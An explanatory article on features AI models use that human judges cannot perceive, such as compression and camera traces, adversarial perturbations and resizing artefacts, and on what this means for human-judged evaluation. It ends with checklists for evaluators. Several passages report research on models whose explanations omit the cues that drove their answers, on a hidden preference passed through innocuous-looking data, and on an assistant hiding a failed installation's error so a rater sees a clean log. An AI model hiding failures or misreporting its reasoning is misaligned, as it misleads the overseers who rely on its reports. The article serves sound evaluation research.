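# Input features that AI models respond to but people cannot perceive, and what they mean for human-judged evaluation

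## When a model responds to something people cannot perceive

AI models process images, sound, video and text as numbers, and some patterns in those numbers change a model's output even though people cannot see or hear them. Examples include the marks that file compression leaves in a photograph and faint patterns spread over all the pixels of a picture. Many evaluations of these models depend on people to label test pictures, rate answers, or confirm that an altered picture still looks the same. If a model responds to something these people cannot perceive, their judgments can miss why it succeeds or fails.

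In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) came across a network that responded to something people cannot perceive by accident. They gave the network two square patches from one photograph and trained it to predict which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch came from. They hoped this would require it to learn what objects look like, since a wheel usually sits below a car door. To stop the network from matching lines that continued from one patch to the other, they left a gap of about half a patch between them and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

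For some photographs, the network found another shortcut. A lens focuses different wavelengths of light differently, so in some cameras the green part of the image is slightly shrunk towards the centre relative to the red and blue. The offset between the colours shows where on the lens a patch came from, and knowing this for both patches is enough to solve the puzzle without recognising wheels or doors. To check this, the researchers trained a second network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Choosing the best tenth makes the network look more accurate than it is, so the stronger evidence is that the error rose to 0.321 when the researchers removed the green-magenta differences. The patches looked almost the same to people after this change. *Improvements to context based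 self-supervised learning* (2017), which discusses the same problem, notes that human vision resolves fine detail in brightness much better than fine detail in colour.

### Terms

The colour offset is a *feature*, meaning a property, like "contains a wheel", that a program can compute from an input and that may change a model's output. A *judge* is a person whose perception or rating supplies a label, a score or a check. An evaluation is *human-judged* if its result depends on what judges perceive in a model's inputs or outputs. A *hidden feature* is one that the model responds to and that the judges cannot perceive under stated viewing or listening conditions. The conditions matter because people who zoom in on a dark branch against a white sky may see strong colour fringing, but they do not see the same fringing in a small patch on a phone screen.

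Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Perturbation size*, written ε, is the largest change an alteration makes to any one of these values. It is usually given as a fraction of 255, so the smallest change such a file can hold is 1/255.

Perturbation size measures how much a file has changed, but not whether a person can perceive the change. For that, psychologists use the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change a person detects at some fixed rate. A common rate is 75% correct in a test with two options, where guessing gives 50%. *Encoding force modulation in two electrotactile feedback parameters strengthens sensory integration* uses this rate for electrical pulses on the skin. The 75% is a convention. According to modern theory, as *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law* explains, there is no hard limit below which differences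 become undetectable. A judge who picks out the altered image 55% of the time looks like a guesser over 20 trials, but over 400 trials, 220 correct answers would be two standard errors above chance.

A model represents each input as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. To test whether an embedding contains a given piece of information, such as how strongly a photograph was compressed, researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the information from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe's accuracy is well above chance, the embedding contains the information. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that linear probes predicted compression, sharpening and resizing from the embeddings of some vision models with more than 80% accuracy.

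### Why a judge may miss a feature

A judge who reports nothing unusual may have been unable to perceive the feature. A change of 1/255 in scattered pixels is usually too faint to see on an ordinary screen, and instruction or practice is unlikely to help much. Someone has to compute the feature with software or magnify it until it is visible.

People concentrating on a task can also fail to notice something unexpected in full view, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence from hospitals and laboratories. In the best-known study, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked straight at it. Expertise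 does not always prevent this. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a fingerprint.

Anyone can see the gorilla once told to look, so it is not a hidden feature in the sense defined above, and better instructions may be enough to fix the evaluation. This kind of miss is hard to test for, because people who have met one surprise start looking for the next. Hults and colleagues count only the first unexpected object as a fair test for this reason, which means an evaluator can ask each judge whether anything seemed odd only about once.

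Judges can see other features clearly but cannot interpret them. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that take in images and text and answer in text. They trained one model, the teacher, to prefer a particular animal. They then had it count coloured shapes in pictures and write eight two-digit numbers from a range that depended on the count. A second model, the student, started from the same base model and trained only on those pictures and numbers. It chose the animal more often than a control student whose numbers came from a teacher without the preference, by up to about 10 percentage points. A person can read every digit in this training data, and every digit obeys the rules of the counting task. Hatami and colleagues propose that learning the numbers shifts the student's parameters slightly in the direction that separates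 the teacher from their shared base model. If that is right, inspecting the digits more closely would not reveal their effect, and the way to find it is to train a model on them and test it.

### What a model encodes, uses and mentions

A model can also "notice" a feature in different senses, since it may encode the feature without changing its output. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that a question asked about in 83 examples. On these examples, linear probes on the image encoders of six vision-language models distinguished blurred from clean images with 72–79% accuracy, but the models' most likely answers changed in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang had chosen the examples because one model's output barely changed on them, so that model's 2% is partly a result of the selection. The other five models, which were not used to select examples, still changed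 their answers in only 6–11% of cases. A successful probe therefore shows that a model could use a feature, but showing that it does requires changing the feature and observing the output.

Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out what influenced its answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models, for example, which of two boxed objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and thickened the outline of one box. They measured the influence of such changes by the *accuracy gap*, which here is the model's accuracy when the thicker box marks the right answer minus its accuracy when it marks the wrong one. However large the gap, these influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning of models without reinforcement-learning training for reasoning. They appeared more often in the reasoning of models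 with that training, but influences in the image appeared less often than influences in the text.

Even a model that mentions a cue may still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions about coloured polygons that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly, and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong answer. The model chose the endorsed answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. When the researchers also added a misleading hint in the text, the model chose the wrong answer 49 times, but only 6 of those explanations mentioned neither cue. An evaluator who scored only how often the explanations mentioned a cue would have recorded a large improvement, even though the model made more errors. This pattern held in three of the four models tested on polygons. People could see these cues, so they could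 compare the explanation with the picture. They cannot do that with a hidden feature, so an explanation that leaves out the colour fringing looks complete to a judge.

### Why changes this small can matter

It may seem odd that a change too faint to see could alter an answer at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the classic explanation, and it takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. An *adversarial perturbation*, a small change that someone computes in order to alter the output, adds $\eta_i$ to each value, so the score moves by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. If no value may move by more than ε, the most effective choice is to move every value by exactly ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it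 is negative. The score then changes by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ the average absolute weight. The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, while $n$ grows with it.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 (an invented figure), moving each value by 1/255 changes the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the model converts a score $s$ into a probability with the usual formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$, raising the score from 0 to 5.9 raises the probability from 50% to 99.7%.

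Random changes of the same size, as measured by ε, barely change the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 1/255, the effects mostly cancel. When every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, the score typically changes by about 0.015, which moves the probability from 50% to 50.4%. An evaluator who adds random noise and finds the answers stable therefore cannot conclude that other changes of that size are harmless.

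Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with changes about the size of the smallest step an image file can record. They argued that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than that. Other researchers have since argued that some of these patterns, called *non-robust features*, do predict the correct label in ordinary data, even though a small perturbation can reverse them. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. A perturbation of a quarter of the full brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a change of that size and can still read the digits, but the pattern does not look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

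The argument assumes that a deep network behaves like a linear model near a given input, and later evidence has weakened that assumption. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that an ordinary input and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The sum above is exact for linear models and shows that many negligible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not establish why a given deep network responds to a given perturbation.

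### Where human judgement enters

Human perception supplies evidence at several points in an evaluation, and a hidden feature can get past each of them.

- People label the test data, and their labels become the right answers. Agreement with labels does not imply perceiving things as the labellers do. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, trained thirteen classifiers on labels from people who were themselves 82–83% accurate. The classifiers reached 84.5–90%, and their mistakes resembled one another's more than they resembled the people's.
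- People confirm that an altered input looks unchanged, or at least still shows the same thing. This check is what entitles an evaluator to call a changed answer an error. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on it when they justified their large perturbations by noting that human observers read the digits without difficulty.
- People rate outputs, or choose the better of two. The ratings may serve as the result of the evaluation or as the signal for further training.
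- Checks of explanations also come down to people reading them. Rahimiakbar and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each explanation named a cue, and had two annotators audit 100 responses. On image cues the two agreed with each other 86% of the time, and this was for cues in plain view.
- People screen training data for unwanted content, or write the rules by which software does so. The number sequences of Hatami and colleagues passed checks on format, range and forbidden words, and the researchers concluded that checking the data alone may not be enough.

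### What judges cannot tell apart

All five face the same limit. We can write an input as a pair $(v, h)$, where $v$ is the part the judges can perceive and $h$ is the part they cannot. A judge's response to the input depends only on $v$, while a model's output $f(v, h)$ may depend on both. Suppose two models $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every item in a test set $(v_1, h_1), \ldots, (v_N, h_N)$. The judges' labels are the same for both models because they depend only on the $v_i$, and their ratings are the same because the judges see the same outputs next to the same visible inputs. Every score that can be computed from these materials is therefore identical for $f$ and $g$, no matter how many judges there are or how good they are. The two models may still disagree about an input $(v_1, h')$ that looks exactly like the first test item and differs only in its hidden part, but the test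 set contains no such input.

No scorer can separate two models that agree on the whole test set. If the models differ only in how they respond to a feature people can't perceive, nobody thinks to add the examples that would separate them. Someone looking through a collection of cat photos may notice that all the cats sit on sofas and ask for cats outdoors, but they won't see that all the photos share a compression setting, so they won't ask for photos with other settings.

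Pairs like $f$ and $g$ are easy to find. Researchers call a learning problem *underspecified* when several different solutions fit the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and it describes a method for training sets of models that perform alike on familiar data but differ on new kinds of data.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's behaviours and training favours the ones they prefer. In their running example, an assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant suppresses the error message. The person sees a clean log and prefers that behaviour. The paper models people as choosing the behaviour they expect to be more valuable, given what they observe.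 Two different accounts of what is valuable can produce the same expectations for every possible observation, and then no amount of feedback can distinguish between them. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It can be large, but in some settings it disappears, even though people still observe only part of what happens. The proof makes the strong assumption that the learning algorithm knows what people believe about the part they cannot observe.

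Suppose a test set has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, all correctly labeled. 95% of the cat pictures are JPEG files and 95% of the dog pictures are PNG files, but the two formats look alike on screen. One model uses only the file type, answering "cat" for JPEG and "dog" for PNG, and gets 95% right. Another classifies by the animal's appearance and also gets 95% right, whatever the format.

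| | Test set as collected | File type independent of content | File types swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the file type | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Model that reads the animal | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The original evaluation produces only the first column. The two models make mistakes on different pictures, so the judges have a little more evidence than in the formal argument. With 1,000 pictures of each animal, the file-type model gets 50 cats and 50 dogs wrong, and many of these will be easy pictures that any competent classifier should get right. A judge who looks through them might suspect a problem, but could not tell from the pictures that it involves the file format. If the link between format and animal were perfect, there would be no errors to examine. Software can settle the question by sorting the original results by format, without anyone looking at the pictures: the model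 is right on every JPEG cat and wrong on every PNG cat.

Similar cases occur in real datasets. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images in which the genuine photographs were JPEG files and the generated images were PNG files. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, had to re-encode every image in the same way before they could trust their robustness results. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created a link between compression and subject by recompressing a standard set of training photographs so that the compression settings correlated with the subject of the picture to a chosen degree. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images that shared it. On the original test images, accuracy held steady while the link was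 weak, then fell as it strengthened.

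## Comparing what the model receives with what the judges see

Judges and models rarely receive the same version of a file, and vendors document many of the differences. An evaluator who suspects a hidden feature can therefore start without testing anyone. The evaluator traces how a test item is processed on its way to the model and to the judges, and notes what only one of them receives.

### From the file to the model and to the screen

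Before a model receives a JPEG photograph, software decodes the file into red, green and blue values for every pixel. Even this step can make the model's input differ from what the judge sees. Phones often store a portrait photograph sideways, with a tag that viewing programs use to turn it upright. Some decoding libraries ignore the tag, so the judge sees the photograph upright and the model receives it sideways.

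Next, the software resizes the picture. For an *image encoder*, a network that turns a picture into an embedding, the software usually shrinks the shorter side to a fixed length, such as 224 pixels, and keeps only the central square. The example photograph shrinks to 299 by 224 pixels, and the crop then removes a quarter of it. Finally, the software rescales the colour values and, for most current models, cuts the picture into small squares. The model turns each square into a *token*, the unit it processes.

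Before the judge sees the picture, a viewing program decodes the same file, adapts the colours to the screen and shrinks the picture to fit the window. The screen and the viewing distance then limit how much detail the judge can see. A person with normal sight can resolve details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) across. A screen pixel a quarter of a millimetre wide covers 1.4 arcminutes at a distance of 60 centimetres but only 0.7 at 1.2 metres, so a judge who sits farther away cannot see the finest detail.

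Online services that run vision-language models have their own resizing rules. Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out these rules for seven models in *Know When to Zoom*, using the vendors' documentation and the token counts the services reported. The table follows a 20-pixel-wide detail in the example photograph. The first row assumes a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels.

| Who receives the photograph | Size on arrival | Width of the detail |
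|---|---|---|
| Judge, whole picture on screen | 1440 × 1080 | 7 pixels |
| Judge, zoomed to full size | one part at a time | 20 pixels |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 2212 × 1659 | 11 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default setting | about 2,300 pixels wide (estimate) | about 12 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | 1824 × 1368 | 9 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default setting | 4000 × 3000 | 20 pixels |

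A judge who looks at the whole photograph on this screen receives less detail than any of these models, but zooming in gives the judge at least as much as any of them. Whether the judge or the model receives more detail can therefore depend on whether the instructions allow zooming, which evaluations seldom record.

For a still picture, the comparison usually turns up differences of these kinds:

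- Only the model receives detail that the viewing program removed when it fitted the picture to the window.
- The crop may remove the edges of the picture before it reaches the model, while the judge sees all of it.
- Small print and distant objects can be legible to a judge who zooms in, although resizing has erased them from the model's copy.

### Detail that never reaches the model

Models also lose some of the detail that judges can see. To measure this loss, Vohra and Xu gave the seven models a test like an optician's letter chart. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain grey background. They varied the height of the letters from 4 to 128 pixels and the width of the background from 1,024 to 8,000 pixels, and recorded the letter height at which each model read half the codes exactly. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this height was 4.2 pixels on the smallest background and 12.0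 on the largest. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a setting that matches its default, it rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels.

If shrinking the image causes the loss, the resizing rule should predict how large the loss is. Claude's current rule keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side of a large image as its older rule did, so letters should have to be 1.74 times as tall to be readable under the older rule. On the largest background, the ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the next largest it was only about 1.55, so the rule explains much of the loss but not all of it. The open model Qwen3.8-27B is a clearer exception, because its host leaves the three smaller backgrounds at full size, yet the smallest readable letter height still grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them. Tracing the input path therefore shows only the most detail a model could use, since the model may fail to use some of what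 it receives.

A judge who can plainly see the colour of a car will mark a wrong answer as a failure of recognition, even though the model may not have received that detail. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, first sending each photograph whole and then sending an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. The tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 50.7% to 83.7% because the tiles avoided rejections. OpenAI's default setting returns an error for very large images, and each rejected photograph counted as a wrong answer although the model had received nothing. When a detail had disappeared, the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43–48% of cases and the Claude models in 5–9%, so Gemini's confidence was a much less reliable sign of whether a detail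 had been lost.

In the extreme case, two images that look different to a judge become the same image for the model. Suppose software halves the width of a picture by replacing each pair of neighbouring pixels, with values $a$ and $b$, by their average. Adding 20 to one and subtracting 20 from the other changes nothing in the result:

$$\frac{(a+20)+(b-20)}{2} = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) looked for marks that cancel in this way under the resizing that vision-language models use. With changes of 20 steps, 48 of 200 benchmark images produced a pair that was identical after resizing. Only 8 pairs remained once the marks also had to lie on flat, mid-toned areas where people could read them. The researchers had first scaled the images to a size that resizing would exactly halve, and none of the 200 originally had a suitable size. Exact collisions should therefore be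 rare in an ordinary test set. Near-collisions don't require this scaling. For example, two parking-lot photographs that differ in one distant number plate may be almost identical by the time they reach the model.

Judges can also approve a change in size that alters a model's answer. In *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), reviewers consistently judged that padding preserved a picture's content. They found that resizing sometimes blurred a picture slightly but rarely changed anything relevant to the task. Some answers still changed, and for seven of the ten models, wrong answers were less stable on small pictures than on large ones.

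### Traces of cameras and software

Besides removing information, resizing leaves a statistical mark on an image, which comes from the formula that computes the new pixels. Compression, sharpening and the camera itself also leave marks. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ryan Ramos, Vladan Stojnić and colleagues searched for these *processing traces* in the embeddings of 47 image encoders. The encoders fall into three groups according to how they were trained. Supervised encoders learn to predict category labels. Self-supervised encoders learn without labels, often by giving the same embedding to two altered copies of one picture. Image-text encoders, such as CLIP, the best known, learn to match pictures with captions.

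The researchers processed ordinary photographs in randomly chosen ways and trained linear probes to identify the choice. They used six JPEG settings, three strengths of sharpening, three sizes (half, original and double) and four interpolation methods, which are formulas for computing new pixels. Guessing would succeed 17%, 33%, 33% and 25% of the time, respectively. Image-text encoders gave the highest accuracies, and self-supervised encoders generally gave the lowest. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above chance.

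Cameras are harder to study because people photograph different things with different equipment. A probe might, for example, use the presence of a bird to predict a long lens. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise the subject, and made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. The pictures came from a collection of 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera data attached. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every image-text encoder and 30% for some. It was higher when the researchers covered less of the picture, which suggests that subject and camera are linked and that the mask was necessary.

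To find out whether the processing traces interfere with recognising objects, the researchers classified each test picture by a vote among the training pictures with the nearest embeddings, and varied how they had processed those pictures:

| Arrangement | Training pictures of the same category | Training pictures of other categories |
|---|---|---|
| All same | processed like the test picture | processed like the test picture |
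| All different | processed differently | processed differently |
| Same category matches | processed like the test picture | processed differently |
| Other categories match | processed differently | processed like the test picture |
| Uniform | processed at random | processed at random |

Accuracy changed considerably when processing correlated with category, as in the third and fourth rows. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the effect of interpolation was mostly negligible. In the "all different" and "uniform" arrangements, accuracy was typically only slightly below the "all same" baseline. The usual robustness test processes every test picture in one new way, which is the "all different" arrangement. An encoder could pass such a test even though the same traces would cause it to make errors in a dataset where they correlate with the subject.

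The third and fourth arrangements are artificial, since they need a different training set for every test picture, but photographs from real cameras gave a similar result. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and without flash. They then gave each encoder one photograph and had it search a collection for the other photograph of the same scene. When the wrong pictures in the collection came from a different type of camera than the query, some encoders almost always ranked the right picture first. When the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query, all 47 encoders did worse, and the success rate of an encoder with near-perfect results could fall below 0.85. In those failures, the encoder ranked a picture of something else from a similar camera above a picture of the same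 scene from a different one.

The paper describes these variations as subtle and often imperceptible, but its experiments tested encoders, not whether people could see the differences. A judge would struggle to tell JPEG quality 95 from 75, but not all of these traces are hidden features. The strongest sharpening might well be visible side by side, and a photograph from a 2008 compact camera often looks different from one taken on a recent phone.

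Compression that people barely notice can change a published ranking of models. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tested vision-language models on questions about marked points in pictures, with the pictures saved at several JPEG qualities from 70 upwards. Changing the JPEG quality was enough to reorder models with similar scores. The paper recommends that such benchmarks use a standard compression setting or, better, a lossless format.

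#### Why image-text encoders keep more of the traces

Ramos and colleagues suspected that the difference between the groups comes from how they are trained. Self-supervised training typically changes a picture's colours, blurs it or turns it grey, and rewards the encoder for producing the same embedding. An encoder that precisely recorded fine details of colour and sharpness would do badly at this. Image-text training usually omits such alterations, called *augmentations*, so it does not train the encoder to discard the traces.

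To test this idea, they trained a CLIP-style encoder on about 15 million captioned pictures, with and without colour, greyscale and blur augmentations, once from scratch and once from an existing encoder. The augmentations greatly reduced both the probes' accuracy on processing traces and the effect of processing on object recognition. Camera traces also declined, though by less and not as consistently. This is good evidence that augmentation matters, but it cannot be the only factor, because SigLIP, another image-text encoder, retains less information about compression than its relatives although its training also lacks heavy augmentation.

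A follow-up by Stojnić and colleagues explains why an encoder would learn the traces. When they recompressed the training photographs, probes could barely detect the JPEG setting if it was unrelated to the subject. As the researchers strengthened the link, the network came to encode compression, and also resizing, camera make and aperture, which they had not manipulated. Such links occur naturally. Among about 40 million captioned web pictures with camera data, photographs of football were taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. When the researchers selected equally large training sets with weaker and stronger links between camera settings and topics, camera information interfered more with the network trained on the stronger links.

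The two explanations are compatible. The link between trace and subject makes the trace useful for predicting a caption, and augmentation makes the trace harder to use. An evaluator who does not know how an encoder was trained can still check both explanations by running the probes and testing whether file properties predict the labels in the test set.

### Naming the dataset a picture came from

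*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) gave people and models the same task and found a large gap between their results. The task, which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced in 2011, is to name the dataset a picture belongs to. The study used three large collections of web pictures: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, which pairs pictures from across the internet with text; and DataComp, which draws on a crawl of the web. A network trained on a million pictures from each collection correctly named the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

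Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning tried the same task. They could browse labelled training pictures for as long as they liked while classifying 100 new ones. Their mean accuracy was 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. The fourteen with experience in computer vision did no better than the others.

The network and the volunteers did not have equal chances to learn, which weakens the gap as evidence that the network uses something people cannot perceive. The network trained on three million labelled pictures, far more than anyone could browse. A volunteer may see that a picture shows a lamp on a white background without knowing how much more common such pictures are in DataComp.

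Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) provide a way to estimate how much visible content could contribute. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, they reduced every picture to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each reduced version. The table compares some of their results with the volunteers' score.

| Who classified, and from what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
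| Volunteers, whole picture | 45.4% |
| Network, average colour of the picture | 48.5% |
| Language model, one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Network, outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Network, whole picture | 82.0% |

A network given only a picture's average colour did slightly better than volunteers who saw the whole picture. YFCC pictures are darker on average, and people can see that difference in brightness. A short caption, which people can also read, gave 63.8%. Much of the network's advantage therefore probably comes from knowing how common visible things are in each collection. A human score on this task measures both what people perceived and what they had learned about the datasets.

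There is also good evidence that part of what the model uses is hidden from people. Liu and He tried to rule this out by blurring the pictures, adding noise, changing the colours and lowering the resolution. Accuracy stayed at 75% or more except at 32 by 32 pixels, where it was 68.4%, and they concluded that faint technical marks were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) reply in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that these changes leave one such mark largely intact. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves marks that depend on the original size.

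In their most convincing test, the researchers generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained to identify which dataset a real picture came from. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of 1,000 textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size more common in CC, the most frequent answer was CC, with between 493 and 571 textures. In a second test, the researchers shrank real pictures to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again to disturb the traces left by the original resizing. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, but this is weaker evidence because shrinking also removes real detail.

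Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that the collections differ little in content. They grouped embeddings from DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, without using the source labels, and the groups matched the sources only 47% of the time. Such grouping finds the largest differences among pictures, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss smaller ones that still identify the source. The captions of Zeng and colleagues show that content differs enough to help identify the source. It is reasonable to conclude that visible content and resizing marks can each support accuracy well above chance, and that the 84.7% does not show how much the network relies on either.

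Several of the cues become visible once someone points them out. Three volunteers mentioned white backgrounds as typical of DataComp, and one noticed that YFCC was darker. Saleknia and Sabokrou display nine pictures from YFCC and CC at their relative sizes and remark that this makes the two datasets almost trivial to tell apart. Showing every picture at the same size hides this cue from the judges, and showing the original sizes easily reveals it. Pointing out a difference in JPEG quality or interpolation method is less likely to help.

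### Video, sound and text

A judge watches every frame of a video in order, while software may pass only some of them to the model. In one of the detectors that Harraq and Aldwairi tested in *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), an image encoder received 10 of 160 frames. The software averaged their embeddings, so the order of the frames could not affect the detector's answer. A judge might object to a jerky movement that never reached this detector.

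In the other direction, ordinary video of a face contains a pulse that viewers do not notice. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin and thereby how much light the skin absorbs. Software can recover the rhythm by averaging the colour of the face in every frame and following the average over time. *Exposing Deepfake with Pixel-wise AR and PPG Correlation from Faint Signals* (2021) traces the technique to W. Verkruysse, who extracted a heart-rate signal from camera video in 2008. A common version, CHROM, divides each colour channel by its average over time and computes

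$$X = 3R - 2G, \qquad Y = 1.5R + G - 1.5B, \qquad S = X - \alpha Y,$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of $X$ divided by that of $Y$. If a lamp brightens all three channels equally, $X$ and $Y$ rise by the same amount, and the change cancels when $\alpha$ is close to 1. A pulse affects the channels unequally, so part of it remains in $S$.

Some detectors of deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered videos of people, assume that a synthetic face has no pulse. A 2025 finding undermines this assumption for face swaps, because the altered video can inherit a valid pulse from the footage underneath. Harraq and Aldwairi therefore turned to videos that software had animated from a single still photograph, which have no underlying footage to supply a pulse. They report AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so 0.5 corresponds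 to guessing. A classifier using the simple CHROM signal reached 0.998, while one using a specialised pulse extractor reached only 0.869. If detection depended on the pulse, the better pulse extractor should have scored higher.

The CHROM classifier also reached 0.998 on a patch of background, which has no blood flow, and its score fell to 0.521 when the researchers shuffled the frames. It was responding mainly to a flicker between consecutive frames, faster than any heartbeat. The flicker partly reflected where the videos came from, since the same kind of detector labelled more than 99% of genuine videos from another collection as fake. The test set had only about 100 genuine videos of nine people, and the classifiers followed the design of published detectors but were not those systems. Still, a detector with a plausible biological rationale and near-perfect accuracy was relying mainly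 on flicker rather than blood flow, and people could not have discovered this by looking at the faces.

An audio recording can contain sounds that people do not hear because their frequency is outside the range of human hearing or because a louder sound masks them. A model may still respond to these sounds. Text can contain characters that are invisible on screen, but a language model still receives them as input.

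### A checklist for each medium

Before collecting any ratings, evaluators can save the model's input for every medium after all preprocessing, along with a screenshot or recording of what the judge receives. They can then show the model's version to a few people. If those people can no longer answer the question, a wrong answer from the model is weak evidence about its ability to recognise things. Evaluators can also use software to list each file's format, size, source and date, and check whether any of these predicts the correct label.

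For images:

- Record the size before and after resizing, the area that the crop keeps, the rotation and the treatment of transparent areas. If an online service hides its preprocessing, compare its token count with the documented rule. This check does not reveal the size for Gemini, which uses about the same number of tokens for small and large pictures.
- Calculate how many pixels the smallest relevant detail occupies on the judge's screen and in the model's input. Count rejected images separately from wrong answers.
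- Note the screen, the viewing distance and whether judges could zoom.
- Save all pictures in one format with one compression setting before comparing groups. Earlier compression and resizing may still leave traces, so check whether the groups differed in the original files.

For video:

- List which frames the model receives, in what order, at what frame rate, and whether it receives the sound.
- Take clips of equal length from the same position in each video and encode them all in the same way.
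- If a detector supposedly relies on the face, run it on the background too. If it supposedly relies on movement or a pulse, shuffle the frames.
- Test it on genuine videos from a source that is absent from the training data, and keep the people in the training and test videos separate.

For sound:

- Compare the sampling rate, the number of channels and any filtering on the two routes.
- Record the volume, the background noise and whether judges used headphones or a loudspeaker.
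- Inspect a plot of the frequencies in the model's input, including those that the judges' equipment does not reproduce.

For text:

- Compare the page as judges see it with the exact characters the model receives, and have software flag any that display as nothing.
- Check whether formatting, links, comments or instructions appear on only one side.
- Record where the software shortens a long document, since judges may be reading pages that the model never received.

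## Measuring what human judges can perceive

Comparing inputs shows what reaches the judges, but not what they perceive in it. To call a change "imperceptible" is to make a claim about people looking at a screen under particular conditions, and only a test on people can support it. Researchers often rely on a number computed from the files instead. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, for example, calls perturbations of 2/255 imperceptible because they pass thresholds on two image-quality scores. One of these, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the average squared change in a pixel value with the full range of 255. The paper takes a score above 40 decibels to mean that people cannot see the change. But if no value moves by more than 2, the ratio is at least

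$$20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{2} \approx 42.1 \text{ decibels},$$

whatever pattern the changes form. Every perturbation of this size passes, so the score adds nothing to what ε already tells us.

The claim that people cannot see a perturbation may be true in a given case. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that researchers often make this claim, but that it does not always hold. For instance, visible artefacts appear when a perturbation has to fool a robust network reliably.

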